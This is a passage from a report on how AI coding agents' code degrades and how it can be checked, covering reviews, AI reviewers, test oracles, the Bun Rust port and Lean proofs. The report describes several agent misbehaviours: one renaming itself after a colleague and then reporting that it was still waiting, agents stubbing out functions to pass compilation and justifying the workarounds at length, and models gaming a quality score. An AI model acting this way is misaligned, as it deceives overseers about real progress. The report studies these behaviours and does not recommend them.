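### Early design choices

Every program depends on decisions made near the start, when the agent knows least about what will come later. In SlopCodeBench, programs got worse because agents kept adding to their first design. Pan and colleagues found that most of the later cost they measured came from early faults that nobody had fixed.

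Agents also tend to make mistakes early in other kinds of work. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run. For example, in one released run from another study, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

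Going back to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or a standing rule, which the agent would have followed again after going back.

The best evidence that design choices in code contribute to the decline comes from the program for viewing file differences. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol put all 7,728 lines in one file. With subagents, it split the program into 22 files and scored clearly higher, even at the same cost. Restarting the single agent with an empty conversation did not close the gap, which suggests that the structure of the code was holding it back. However, there was only one run per setup, and GPT-5.6 Sol also put a second program in one file without any clear loss. GPT-6.1 Sol, working alone, typically used about 21 files in these long runs, so newer models may start with better structures.

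### What training rewards

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score measures only whether the code works, this training doesn't directly encourage code that is easy to extend.

Published accounts suggest that training mainly rewards code that works. In KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the most heavily weighted reward goes only to attempts that pass every test, including the old ones. Smaller rewards and penalties cover repeated text, faulty tool calls and partial progress, and a second model judges how the agent diagnosed the bug and checked its fix. None of these measures how easily someone could change the code later. The team did consider quality when choosing example runs to train on, scoring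 them for following the project's conventions and keeping changes small. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, also finds that methods for generating code from a description mainly reward working code.

Some developers reward more than working code. Cursor's reward for Composer 2 also covers succinctness and good engineering practice, with additional rewards for coding style. These rewards still depend on the change the agent has just made, but a poor structure may not cause problems until several requests later. An agent that hard-codes `.py` in a search tool passes all the tests for that request, and the next request, if training includes it at all, is a separate task.

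Even the tests used to check correctness can be faulty. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public set of training tasks, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two other benchmarks than models trained on the originals.

There is little direct evidence that rewards cause the decay. A clean test would train two copies of one model, reward only one for code that makes later changes easier, and compare the results over many requests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, and only 70 of them measured any kind of quality beyond the one they set out to improve. Kadam describes two features of training, scoring systems that favour long answers and a bias in one training algorithm, that may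 make code longer than necessary, but notes that the studies behind them did not look at code quality directly. A reward for maintainability could also be easy to game. Kadam reports that some models trained on a single automated quality score learned to produce trivial code.

Agents can write simpler code when they get feedback about it, so at least some of the decay comes from habit. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents working on SlopCodeBench received reports on their most complex functions and revised 87% to 94% of the functions flagged. Erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, compared with 0.47 or more for the newer models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The feedback had no clear effect on correctness. The paper suggests the programs may be too small to show an effect, since real codebases are orders of magnitude larger.

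### The same problems in human teams

People described this decay long before language models wrote code. Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over time, began setting out his laws of software evolution in the 1970s. Under his law of continuing change, a program in real-world use must keep adapting or become less and less satisfactory. Under his law of increasing complexity, each change makes the program more complex unless someone works to prevent it. Many maintainers apparently do that work, since erosion rose in only about half of the human projects that SlopCodeBench's researchers sampled.

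David Parnas argued in his 1994 paper *Software Aging* that programs age when their owners fail to adapt them to new needs, and also when people change them without understanding the original design. He called the second cause "ignorant surgery". Each such change makes the design harder to understand, so the next person is more likely to make the same mistake. An agent that starts a session with no memory of earlier ones is in a similar position every time, unless someone has written down the reasons for the design. Human teams have the same difficulty when members leave, but usually some people who remember the reasons stay.

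People also make mistakes, receive vague requests and are constrained by early decisions, and nobody keeps 700,000 lines in mind. The main difference from agents is that a developer can ask a colleague about an unclear request and may have to change their own tangled function next month. Developers under deadline can still be rewarded for shipping code that barely works, much as models are rewarded for passing tests.

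Adding workers doesn't solve the problem for people either. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks argued that each person added to a project increases the communication it needs. Melvin Conway had observed in 1968 that systems tend to mirror how the organisations that design them communicate. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when an agent rebuilt the interpreter for the programming language Lua, writing the core itself and giving nine standard libraries to subagents. The resulting interpreter failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed, and 69 of those tests needed the libraries to call back into a part of the core that no agent had been told to provide.

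## What does a person catch by running the program, and what by reading the code?

Someone who tried the rebuilt Lua interpreter on a few short scripts might have noticed nothing wrong, because most of its extra failures appeared only when a standard library had to call back into the core. A vibe coder judges every program by trying it this way, while a reviewer also reads the code.

### Running the program

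Suppose an online shop issues each voucher to one customer, who types in its code to get credit. An agent might write this:

```python
def redeem(code, customer):
    voucher = find_voucher(code)
    if voucher.uses_left > 0:
        add_credit(customer, voucher.amount)
        voucher.uses_left = voucher.uses_left - 1
        save(voucher)
```

The shop's owner redeems a voucher, sees the credit appear, then tries the same code again and correctly gets nothing. But the function never checks that the voucher belongs to this customer, so anyone who guesses a code can spend someone else's. If two requests arrive at almost the same moment, the function may read one use left for both and add the credit twice. A mistyped code may also crash the page, depending on what `find_voucher` returns when it finds no match. A programmer could find all three problems by reading the code for a few minutes,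 while the owner, testing the shop alone, would probably find only the crash.

Experienced reviewers are wary of code like this even when automated checks pass. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who review code. If a human had written the change and the checks had passed, 86.2% would probably accept a routine clean-up without further explanation, but only 12.1% would do so for code that handles simultaneous operations, and 8.4% for logins and other security-sensitive code.

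Trying a feature a few more times does little to reveal a rare fault. If a fault shows up in one use out of 1,000, someone who tries the feature 20 times has about a 2% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance. If a shop's customers use the feature 1,000 times a day, the fault will show up about once a day.

Programs that run but give wrong answers are also common. *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild the functions of open-source libraries in another language, from Python to JavaScript or from C and C++ to Rust. For each of the 600 tasks, the agent got a description of the functions and four worked examples. The new program's output was then compared with the original's, character by character, on about 40 hidden inputs per task. About 40% of the programs that ran gave different output. That figure comes from open-weight models of early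 2026 or before, and the comparison can fail a program for a formatting slip.

Many of the failed programs gave wrong results on most of their inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model tested, got 63% of the individual JavaScript cases right and completed 51% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the harness. By a rough calculation, the programs that failed were right on about a fifth of their inputs on average. Anyone who compared a handful of outputs with the original would have noticed. But a vibe coder usually has no original to compare with, and many of these libraries did cryptography or scientific calculation, where a wrong result looks much like a right one.

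Running a program also becomes a less thorough check as the program grows. Ten features make 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 100 features make 4,950. People tend to try the feature they just asked for rather than older ones. In SlopCodeBench, when GPT-5.5 got a new feature working, the program failed an older test nearly half the time. Someone who tried only the new feature would have accepted all of those programs.

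Some faults show up only when the program runs. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes a contributor whose generated code kept exceeding the time limits on a project's test servers. The problem lay in the servers, not the program's logic, and the contributor submitted change after change to find limits that worked. A reader couldn't have told from the code how fast the servers were.

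### Steering by the result

Vibe coders also use what they see to decide what to ask for next, and people seem to be good at this. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, asked people to recreate a picture of an animal by telling GPT-5 what to draw. GPT-5 wrote each drawing in SVG, a language that describes an image as shapes. In each round, a participant compared the two latest drawings with the target, kept the better one and wrote the next instruction. Participants saw the pictures but not the code. In other runs, GPT-5 also chose the drawings and wrote the instructions. Other people then rated how closely each drawing matched its target.

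Both groups started about level. Over 15 rounds the ratings of the human-led drawings rose by 23%, while those of the AI-led ones fell. The researchers also split the two jobs between people and GPT-5:

| Who wrote the instructions | Who chose the version to keep | Average rating, rounds 13 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 2.70 |
| People | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 | People | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |

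The difference between the top two rows could be chance, so people seem to have contributed mainly through their instructions. Their instructions averaged 18 words and mostly named something to change, while GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the target in detail. Capping GPT-5's instructions at 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help. Claude Opus 4.5 gave better instructions than GPT-5, reaching 2.25, but its drawings didn't improve from round to round either.

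The gap between GPT-5 and people doesn't seem to come from what the model could see. In the main experiment, GPT-5 worked from the SVG code without the picture. When Hu and colleagues gave it only the picture, it still trailed people by 0.59 points, and with both the code and the picture it trailed by 1.25. Its drawings didn't improve from round to round in either case.

Drawing is an unusually favourable task for people who don't read code, because looking at a drawing of a giraffe checks nearly everything the program does, and they can compare it with the target picture. The voucher function, by contrast, has behaviour that its owner never sees. The experiment also used models from 2025, and no drawing had several months of earlier features to break. It is good evidence that people should decide what to change next, but it can't show that looking at the result is enough for ordinary software.

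### What reviewers reject

METR (2026) tested what reading the code adds when the tests already pass. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge each one, without knowing who had written it. Nearly all the changes had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. They came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

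Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed these failures. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more that passed without working properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, but both figures are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

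The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The human versions of these changes averaged only 17 lines, so the result shows what careful reading finds in small changes. It may also be out of date. In CropChat, which used mid-2026 models and much larger changes, the quality check rejected only 2.1% of the runs that passed the tests. But an LLM did that check, and it may be more lenient than a maintainer who has to keep working with the code.

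Rejected pull requests give limited evidence of what reviewers catch, because most reviewers don't explain their decision. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussion of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. The sample came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests from the first seven months of 2025. In 67.9% of cases, nobody gave a reason. Among the 545 from agents, reviewers rejected about six for bugs or incompatibility and eight, seven of them from Claude Code, for being too large to review. They rejected none of the human ones for size. The most common stated reason was that the project had chosen another solution, which has little to do with the quality of the code.

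Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, drew on the same collection and also counted failing automated checks as evidence. They attributed 35.7% of 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent. In 79.1% of the 364 accepted pull requests they examined, the agent made no visible revision in response to a reviewer, and no reviewer added a correction. The records don't show whether the agents got those changes right the first time or the reviewers didn't look hard enough to find problems. When reviewers did step in, they mostly dealt with missing tests, configuration and project conventions, not the main behaviour.

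Reviewers miss a lot in human-written code too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were later approved. It argues that subtle logic errors and unusual inputs are hard to spot without knowing the surrounding program well. The voucher function was easy to check because it was six lines long and I had stated the shop's rules.

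A person who reads the code also comes to understand the program. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) classified comments from 300 open-source projects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. For agent-written code, the share was 17%. Reviewers may have asked fewer questions because they didn't expect useful answers.

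### How much a person can read

Researchers studied reading speed most closely in the era of formal inspections, when teams of three or four people read code line by line. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects several of the results. In a 1991 study by Russell, inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when reading 150 lines an hour, but in only 0.8% at 750 lines an hour. Basili and Perricone reported a similar drop, from 1.6% at 50 lines an hour to 0.6% at 200. The usual advice was to read 100 to 200 lines an hour for no more than two hours.

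There is less evidence about the length of the change. Barnard and Price reported that inspectors found 72% more errors when the pieces were smaller, but no experiment had systematically varied size. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two studies that found review less effective for larger changes. It also quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 usually too large. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of Google's Chromium OS, found that the number of directories a change touched best predicted whether reviewers would miss a security fault, and that reviewers caught more when they spent longer.

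An agent can easily write 2,000 lines in a day. Russell's figures give a rough idea of what reading them would involve:

| Lines read per hour | Time to read 2,000 lines | Lines with errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13.3 hours | 74 |
| 450 | 4.4 hours | 30 |
| 750 | 2.7 hours | 16 |

One person can't read 2,000 new lines every day at the careful speed. At 750 lines an hour, the reading fits into a morning, but the reader misses at least 58 of the 74 errors that slower reading would find. The inspectors found about six errors an hour at every speed. If that holds more generally, the number of errors a person catches depends mainly on how long they read, so when an agent writes twice as much code and the reader has no more time, the reader misses nearly all the additional errors.

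The error rates come from human-written code of more than 30 years ago and shouldn't be used to predict how many errors an agent makes. Agents' code may also be quicker to read per line, because so much of it is duplicated. Fast reading is normal in practice. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) recorded about 630 lines an hour, including blank lines and comments. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes one organisation where developers who checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues reading at a little over 200 found 68%. The colleagues also hadn't written the code themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading speed.

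Rick Brewster has said he cannot possibly review the 180,000 lines Claude wrote for Paint.NET. At 150 lines an hour, reading them once would take 1,200 hours, or 150 eight-hour days.

A survey published in 2026 and project records up to late 2025 suggest that review is already falling behind. Rahman and colleagues found that 77.8% of the reviewers they surveyed said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 51.0% said they put off or skip very large ones that the author hasn't split up. These answers are self-reported, and the survey probably attracted people with strong views. Zhong and colleagues found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more comments per discussion on agent-written code than on human-written code, partly because agents offered to do things they couldn't, such as opening a second pull request.

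Less experienced contributors seem to add most to the load on reviewers. Asdaque and colleagues split 1,719 people in half by experience and compared their 22,953 agent-written pull requests, again from AIDev. Pull requests from the less experienced half changed 1.47 times as many files, drew 4.52 times as many review comments and took 5.16 times as long to resolve. Projects accepted them 31% less often.

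The paper calls all of these people vibe coders because they submitted an agent's work, whether or not they had read it. It measures experience as GitHub commits divided by account age, so a veteran who works mainly on private code counts as a novice. The comment counts are also small. Routine chores averaged 0.86 comments in one group and 0.13 in the other, so most pull requests in either group probably drew none. The comparison doesn't adjust for change size, which could explain some of the extra comments and delay. If so, asking novices for smaller changes would help reviewers more than asking for better ones.

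### Can AI reviewers do the reading?

If people can't read code fast enough, another model might be able to review it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, using 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that a person later confirmed and fixed. The AI reviewer could explore the project and run code, wasn't told that there was a bug, and ranked its comments by severity. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

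Some of these bugs had got past the project's own reviewers and reached users. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of those, compared with 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging. So an AI reviewer can catch many bugs that human reviewers miss. These figures don't show how many of the model's other comments were useful, and they can't include bugs that nobody has found yet. Models may also have seen some of the later fixes in training.

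The same reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that they could recognise only by looking elsewhere in the project. On 800 changes from a company's private code, which contained far more bugs of that kind, their performance fell by up to 25.5%. They ran code in fewer than one in ten steps and sometimes trusted a misleading comment or description. People have similar difficulties when reading a large program, but Yang, He and colleagues didn't compare how quickly AI reviewers and people lose accuracy as the code gets larger.

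Approval by an AI reviewer is weaker evidence than these catch rates suggest. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Opus 5.5 approved 45% of the wrong changes at the best setting and 67% at its lowest effort. The models rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer to approve or block changes.

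By the same strict standard, about one in six Django changes that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. A reviewer that approves 45% of the wrong changes and 91% of the right ones would reduce that to about one in eleven of the changes it approves. That is well worth the nine cents a review that Opus cost, but it leaves about half the problem. The standard may be too strict, though, because for 32 of the 55 changes it counts as wrong, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checks. A human reviewer might have approved those too.

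Other benchmarks give lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught about a third of known defects, but the two main setups couldn't run code or use other tools, and some of the models were older. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed faults and false alarms. They scored 0.847 on artificial examples and 0.066 on real pull requests. The models almost never flagged code that queries a database once for every item in a list when a single query would do. A shop owner wouldn't notice this fault with ten orders, because the page would slow down only as orders built up.

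Someone also has to decide which of an AI reviewer's comments to act on. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. The data end in November 2025, and newer AI reviewers may be more reliable. The AI suggestions that developers adopted also added more length and complexity to the code than the human ones did. If a vibe coder passes every comment back to the agent, nobody decides which suggestions to reject, and the program may grow with each review.

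## Can tests, reference programs or proofs take the place of reading?

Agents write code faster than people can read it, and AI reviewers still approve many wrong changes. Some teams have instead relied on an oracle, which is any automatic way to check whether output is right, such as a test suite, an older program that does the same job, or a proof checker. In 2026, agents using oracles produced two programs of roughly 800,000 lines each and a mathematical proof of 43 million lines. Almost certainly, nobody has read any of the three in full.

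### Two large rewrites

Bun is a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory explicitly. Forgetting to release it, or releasing it twice, had caused many leaks and crashes in Bun. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

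*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product.

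Sumner asked for a close translation without redesign, so each of the 1,448 Zig files became a Rust file that did the same things in the same way. He first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate common Zig patterns, and agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. The conclusions went into two guides, which Sumner read over. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents worked at once. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change without its author's reasoning and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them noticed that some code, which had compiled and looked plausible, freed memory while a library was still using it.

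None of the Rust code worked at first. Agents cleared about 16,000 compiler errors and then turned to Bun's tests, which are written in TypeScript and so run unchanged whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests that make about 1.39 million checks. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. He had also checked that the tests were running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

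He says he read "a lot of the code" side by side with the Zig, but he can't have read it all. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them in 11 days would have meant more than 3,800 lines an hour, day and night. He spent most of his time watching the agents' output. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the agents' instructions and let them redo the work.

GitHub rewrote the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its Copilot coding tools, piece by piece. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026), the rewrite's lead engineer, puts the result at 800,000 lines of Rust and thinks nobody could have afforded such a rewrite before agents. It took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The old TypeScript and the new Rust could call each other, so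 GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates wrote the parts that connect the runtime to other languages and reviewed the work. He puts the cost at about $120,000 and notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 150 lines an hour, reading them once would have taken nine people working full-time for the whole project. If the 128 pull requests contained all the new Rust, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, far too many for a careful review.

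### What Bun's tests missed

Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison found traces of it in his own installation and concluded that millions of devices were using it. By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. The new release also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, so the rewrite may well have removed more faults than it added. However, some of those fixes may come from other work on the same release, and the 19 regressions are only those noticed in the first eight weeks.

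Most of them came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, Bun used code inside an assertion, a check that some assumption holds, to add a file to the list that its development server watches for changes. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, along with the code inside it. The feature worked in debug builds and broke in the ones users received. Someone comparing the two files line by line could easily have missed this, and the two AI reviewers evidently did.

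Reading would probably have caught another of the regressions. An agent set a table's size to 64 and noted in a comment that the number was a placeholder until a later step, but nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. Presumably no test used that many names. The lower limit also exposed a counting mistake that agents had copied from the Zig code, since a close translation keeps the original's faults.

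The team has since added fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing doesn't need a list of right answers, since a crash is always wrong. After 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers, fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests. This kind of fuzzing won't reveal a parser that returns the wrong result without crashing.

### Proofs that a computer checks

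Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody chose, a mathematical proof covers every case. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes each definition, statement and step in a formal language, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks every step. A reader can trust a ten-million-line proof as much as a ten-line proof, because a single invalid step makes the check fail.

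In August 2026, dozens of agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that they worked largely on their own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a multi-year effort to formalise the theorem. He compiled the agents' proof himself on a 96-core machine and reports in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it checks out.

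Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work uncovered many misprints and 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved that theorem by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. So a checker can find faults in work that experts have relied on for decades.

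Lean can't check whether a proved statement is the one people had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Someone who wants a proof that a program sorts lists might require only that the output be in order, and a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

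For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a tool to confirm that the agents' statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. The classification has no such ready-made statement. Buzzard writes on Xena that the definitions it needs take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. He has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. At 150 lines an hour, reading all the definitions would take about 37 hours, probably longer for material this difficult, but the proof is some 7,700 times as long as the definitions.

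Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the true group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad and lets extra groups onto the list.

Sometimes the checked statement differs from the paper's claim. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the code could think it had checked the whole paper. Checking still matters, since a sign error has already invalidated three of the papers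 without Lean code. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to verify that the statements match the originals.

The proof checker can be wrong too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the next version fixes it. Everyone who uses Lean depends on the same checker, so many people have a reason to look for such bugs, and they can recheck old proofs with the corrected version.

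### Why size did less harm

In the earlier formula for compounding errors, a large program's success depends heavily on the share of errors that checking catches. An oracle that covers the whole task can keep this share high at any size, because a longer program can have more tests and every step of a longer proof still gets checked. The agent learns of each error and tries again. This works for a port because the old program already defines what the new one should do. In new work, someone has to decide what they want before any check can exist. Size should therefore do less harm in a port than in new work.

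The successful projects fit this argument, but besides an oracle, the agents also had a complete design to follow. Bun and the Copilot runtime already existed, and both proofs followed published mathematics. The agents on the Fermat project worked from a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. They didn't have to guess at requirements or choose a structure that would still work many steps later, two likely reasons agents do worse on large programs.

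How the work was divided also mattered. The agents' first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, even though they had the same proof checker, because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. According to Anthropic, they succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a map of the theorems and their dependencies. An agent could then prove one statement, and other agents could find the result and build on it. Dividing work this way is much easier in mathematics than in most software, because a theorem's statement contains everything other agents need to use it, while a function's name and inputs usually leave some of its behaviour unstated.

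In ProgramBench, agents rebuild programs that they can run but not read, which shows how far a reference program gets an agent without a design. The first results came out in May 2026, the same month as the Bun port.

| | Bun port | Fermat proof | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design to follow | All the source code | A published proof | None |
| Check available to the agents | More than 60,000 tests | Lean | The original program, on inputs the agent thinks of |
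| Effort | Up to 64 agents for 11 days, under one engineer | Dozens of agents for 11 days, with occasional instructions | One agent for up to six hours, unsupervised |
| Result | All tests passed, 19 known regressions | Complete proof | No program fully rebuilt |

A reference program shows the expected output only for the inputs an agent tries, so an option that the agent never tries can be wrong without any sign of it. A test suite like Bun's also supplies the inputs. Telling an agent to try out the original program's whole interface first raised its average score on hard ProgramBench tasks only modestly, so trying too few inputs seems to explain some of the failures, but probably not most.

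The comparison also favours Bun because its agents used a stronger model and had far more time, and an engineer corrected their instructions when things went wrong. Any of these could account for much of the difference. Companies also have little reason to write about rewrites that failed. A cleaner test would have the same agents port programs of several sizes, withholding the source code in some runs and the tests in others.

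So far, the evidence supports the claim that agents can finish very large tasks when people have already settled what each part should do and a thorough check covers each part. It does not support the broader claim that an oracle makes size harmless.

### When agents write or game the check

Bun's tests were older than the Rust code they checked, and the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem came from a library that people maintain. Tests that an agent writes for its own code lack this independence. If an agent wrote the voucher function from the earlier example, its tests would probably confirm that a voucher code works only once. But if it never considered that one customer might use another's code, it wouldn't test for that either. In one WideSWE task, an agent used the wrong data format in both its code and its tests, so the tests passed.

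A second agent that writes tests from the same request can catch the first agent's mistakes, but if the request omits who owns a voucher, both may overlook ownership. Reviewers that use the same model as the author have a similar weakness. Two such reviewers checked every line of Bun's first translation, and 19 regressions still reached the new version.

Agents also sometimes satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for all the parts of Bun to compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the job, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within a few hours. This is one engineer's account, and he doesn't say how many stubs there were. The tests would have exposed most of them later, but a stub in code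 that no test runs could have survived, as the table size of 64 did.

Lean has its own stub, a placeholder called `sorry` that stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts a file with one but issues a warning, and the placeholder shows up in the list of axioms that the finished theorem depends on. Anthropic reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a gap of this kind. Ordinary test suites have no such list, so someone has to check that every test is still there and still runs, as Sumner did before merging.

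### Changes after the check

Even a complete set of tests or a full reference program covers only what the software does today. After a port, the old program is a good reference until someone asks for a feature it never had. That feature needs its own requirements and tests. The old tests can still show whether adding it broke something, which is more protection than most new programs have.

A proof's statement never changes, so nobody has to maintain the proof to keep the result, but the form of its code can matter to people who want to build on it. Anthropic notes that the Fermat code is mostly machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, although Buzzard says that such output is now robust enough for others to build on. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes an attempt at something easier to reuse, a library of some 16 million lines that researchers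 and agents can import into new proofs. The library is based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

Bun's team has to keep changing the program. About 4% of the new Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler no longer guarantees that memory is handled correctly, and the team plans to reduce that share over time. Sumner says the Rust code feels very similar to the old Zig code, and that anyone who understands the Zig will understand the Rust. His team knew how Bun worked from years of writing and fixing the original. A team that asks agents for an entirely new program of the same size, and doesn't read it, won't have that knowledge.

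## What has happened to AI-written code in real projects?

Benchmarks such as SlopCodeBench show what happens to a program when only an agent works on it. In a real project, people also fix, rewrite and delete code, which could slow the decay or hide it. There is now plenty of real code to study. Robbes and Matricon (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that 22% to 29% had used one. Commits made with an agent's help were larger than those people made alone.

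### Speed and complexity after adoption

Most projects get more complex over time with or without AI, so comparing a project before and after it adopts an agent would overstate the agent's effect. Researchers instead match each project that adopts an agent with similar projects that don't, and compare how much the two groups change over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. If complexity rose from 100 to 150 among the adopters and from 100 to 120 among the others, the estimated effect would be 150/120, an increase of 25%. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the agent.

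*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated adoption from the first Cursor settings file in a project's history, and matched the adopters to 1,380 other projects by programming language, age and recent activity. Half of the adopters had three contributors or fewer.

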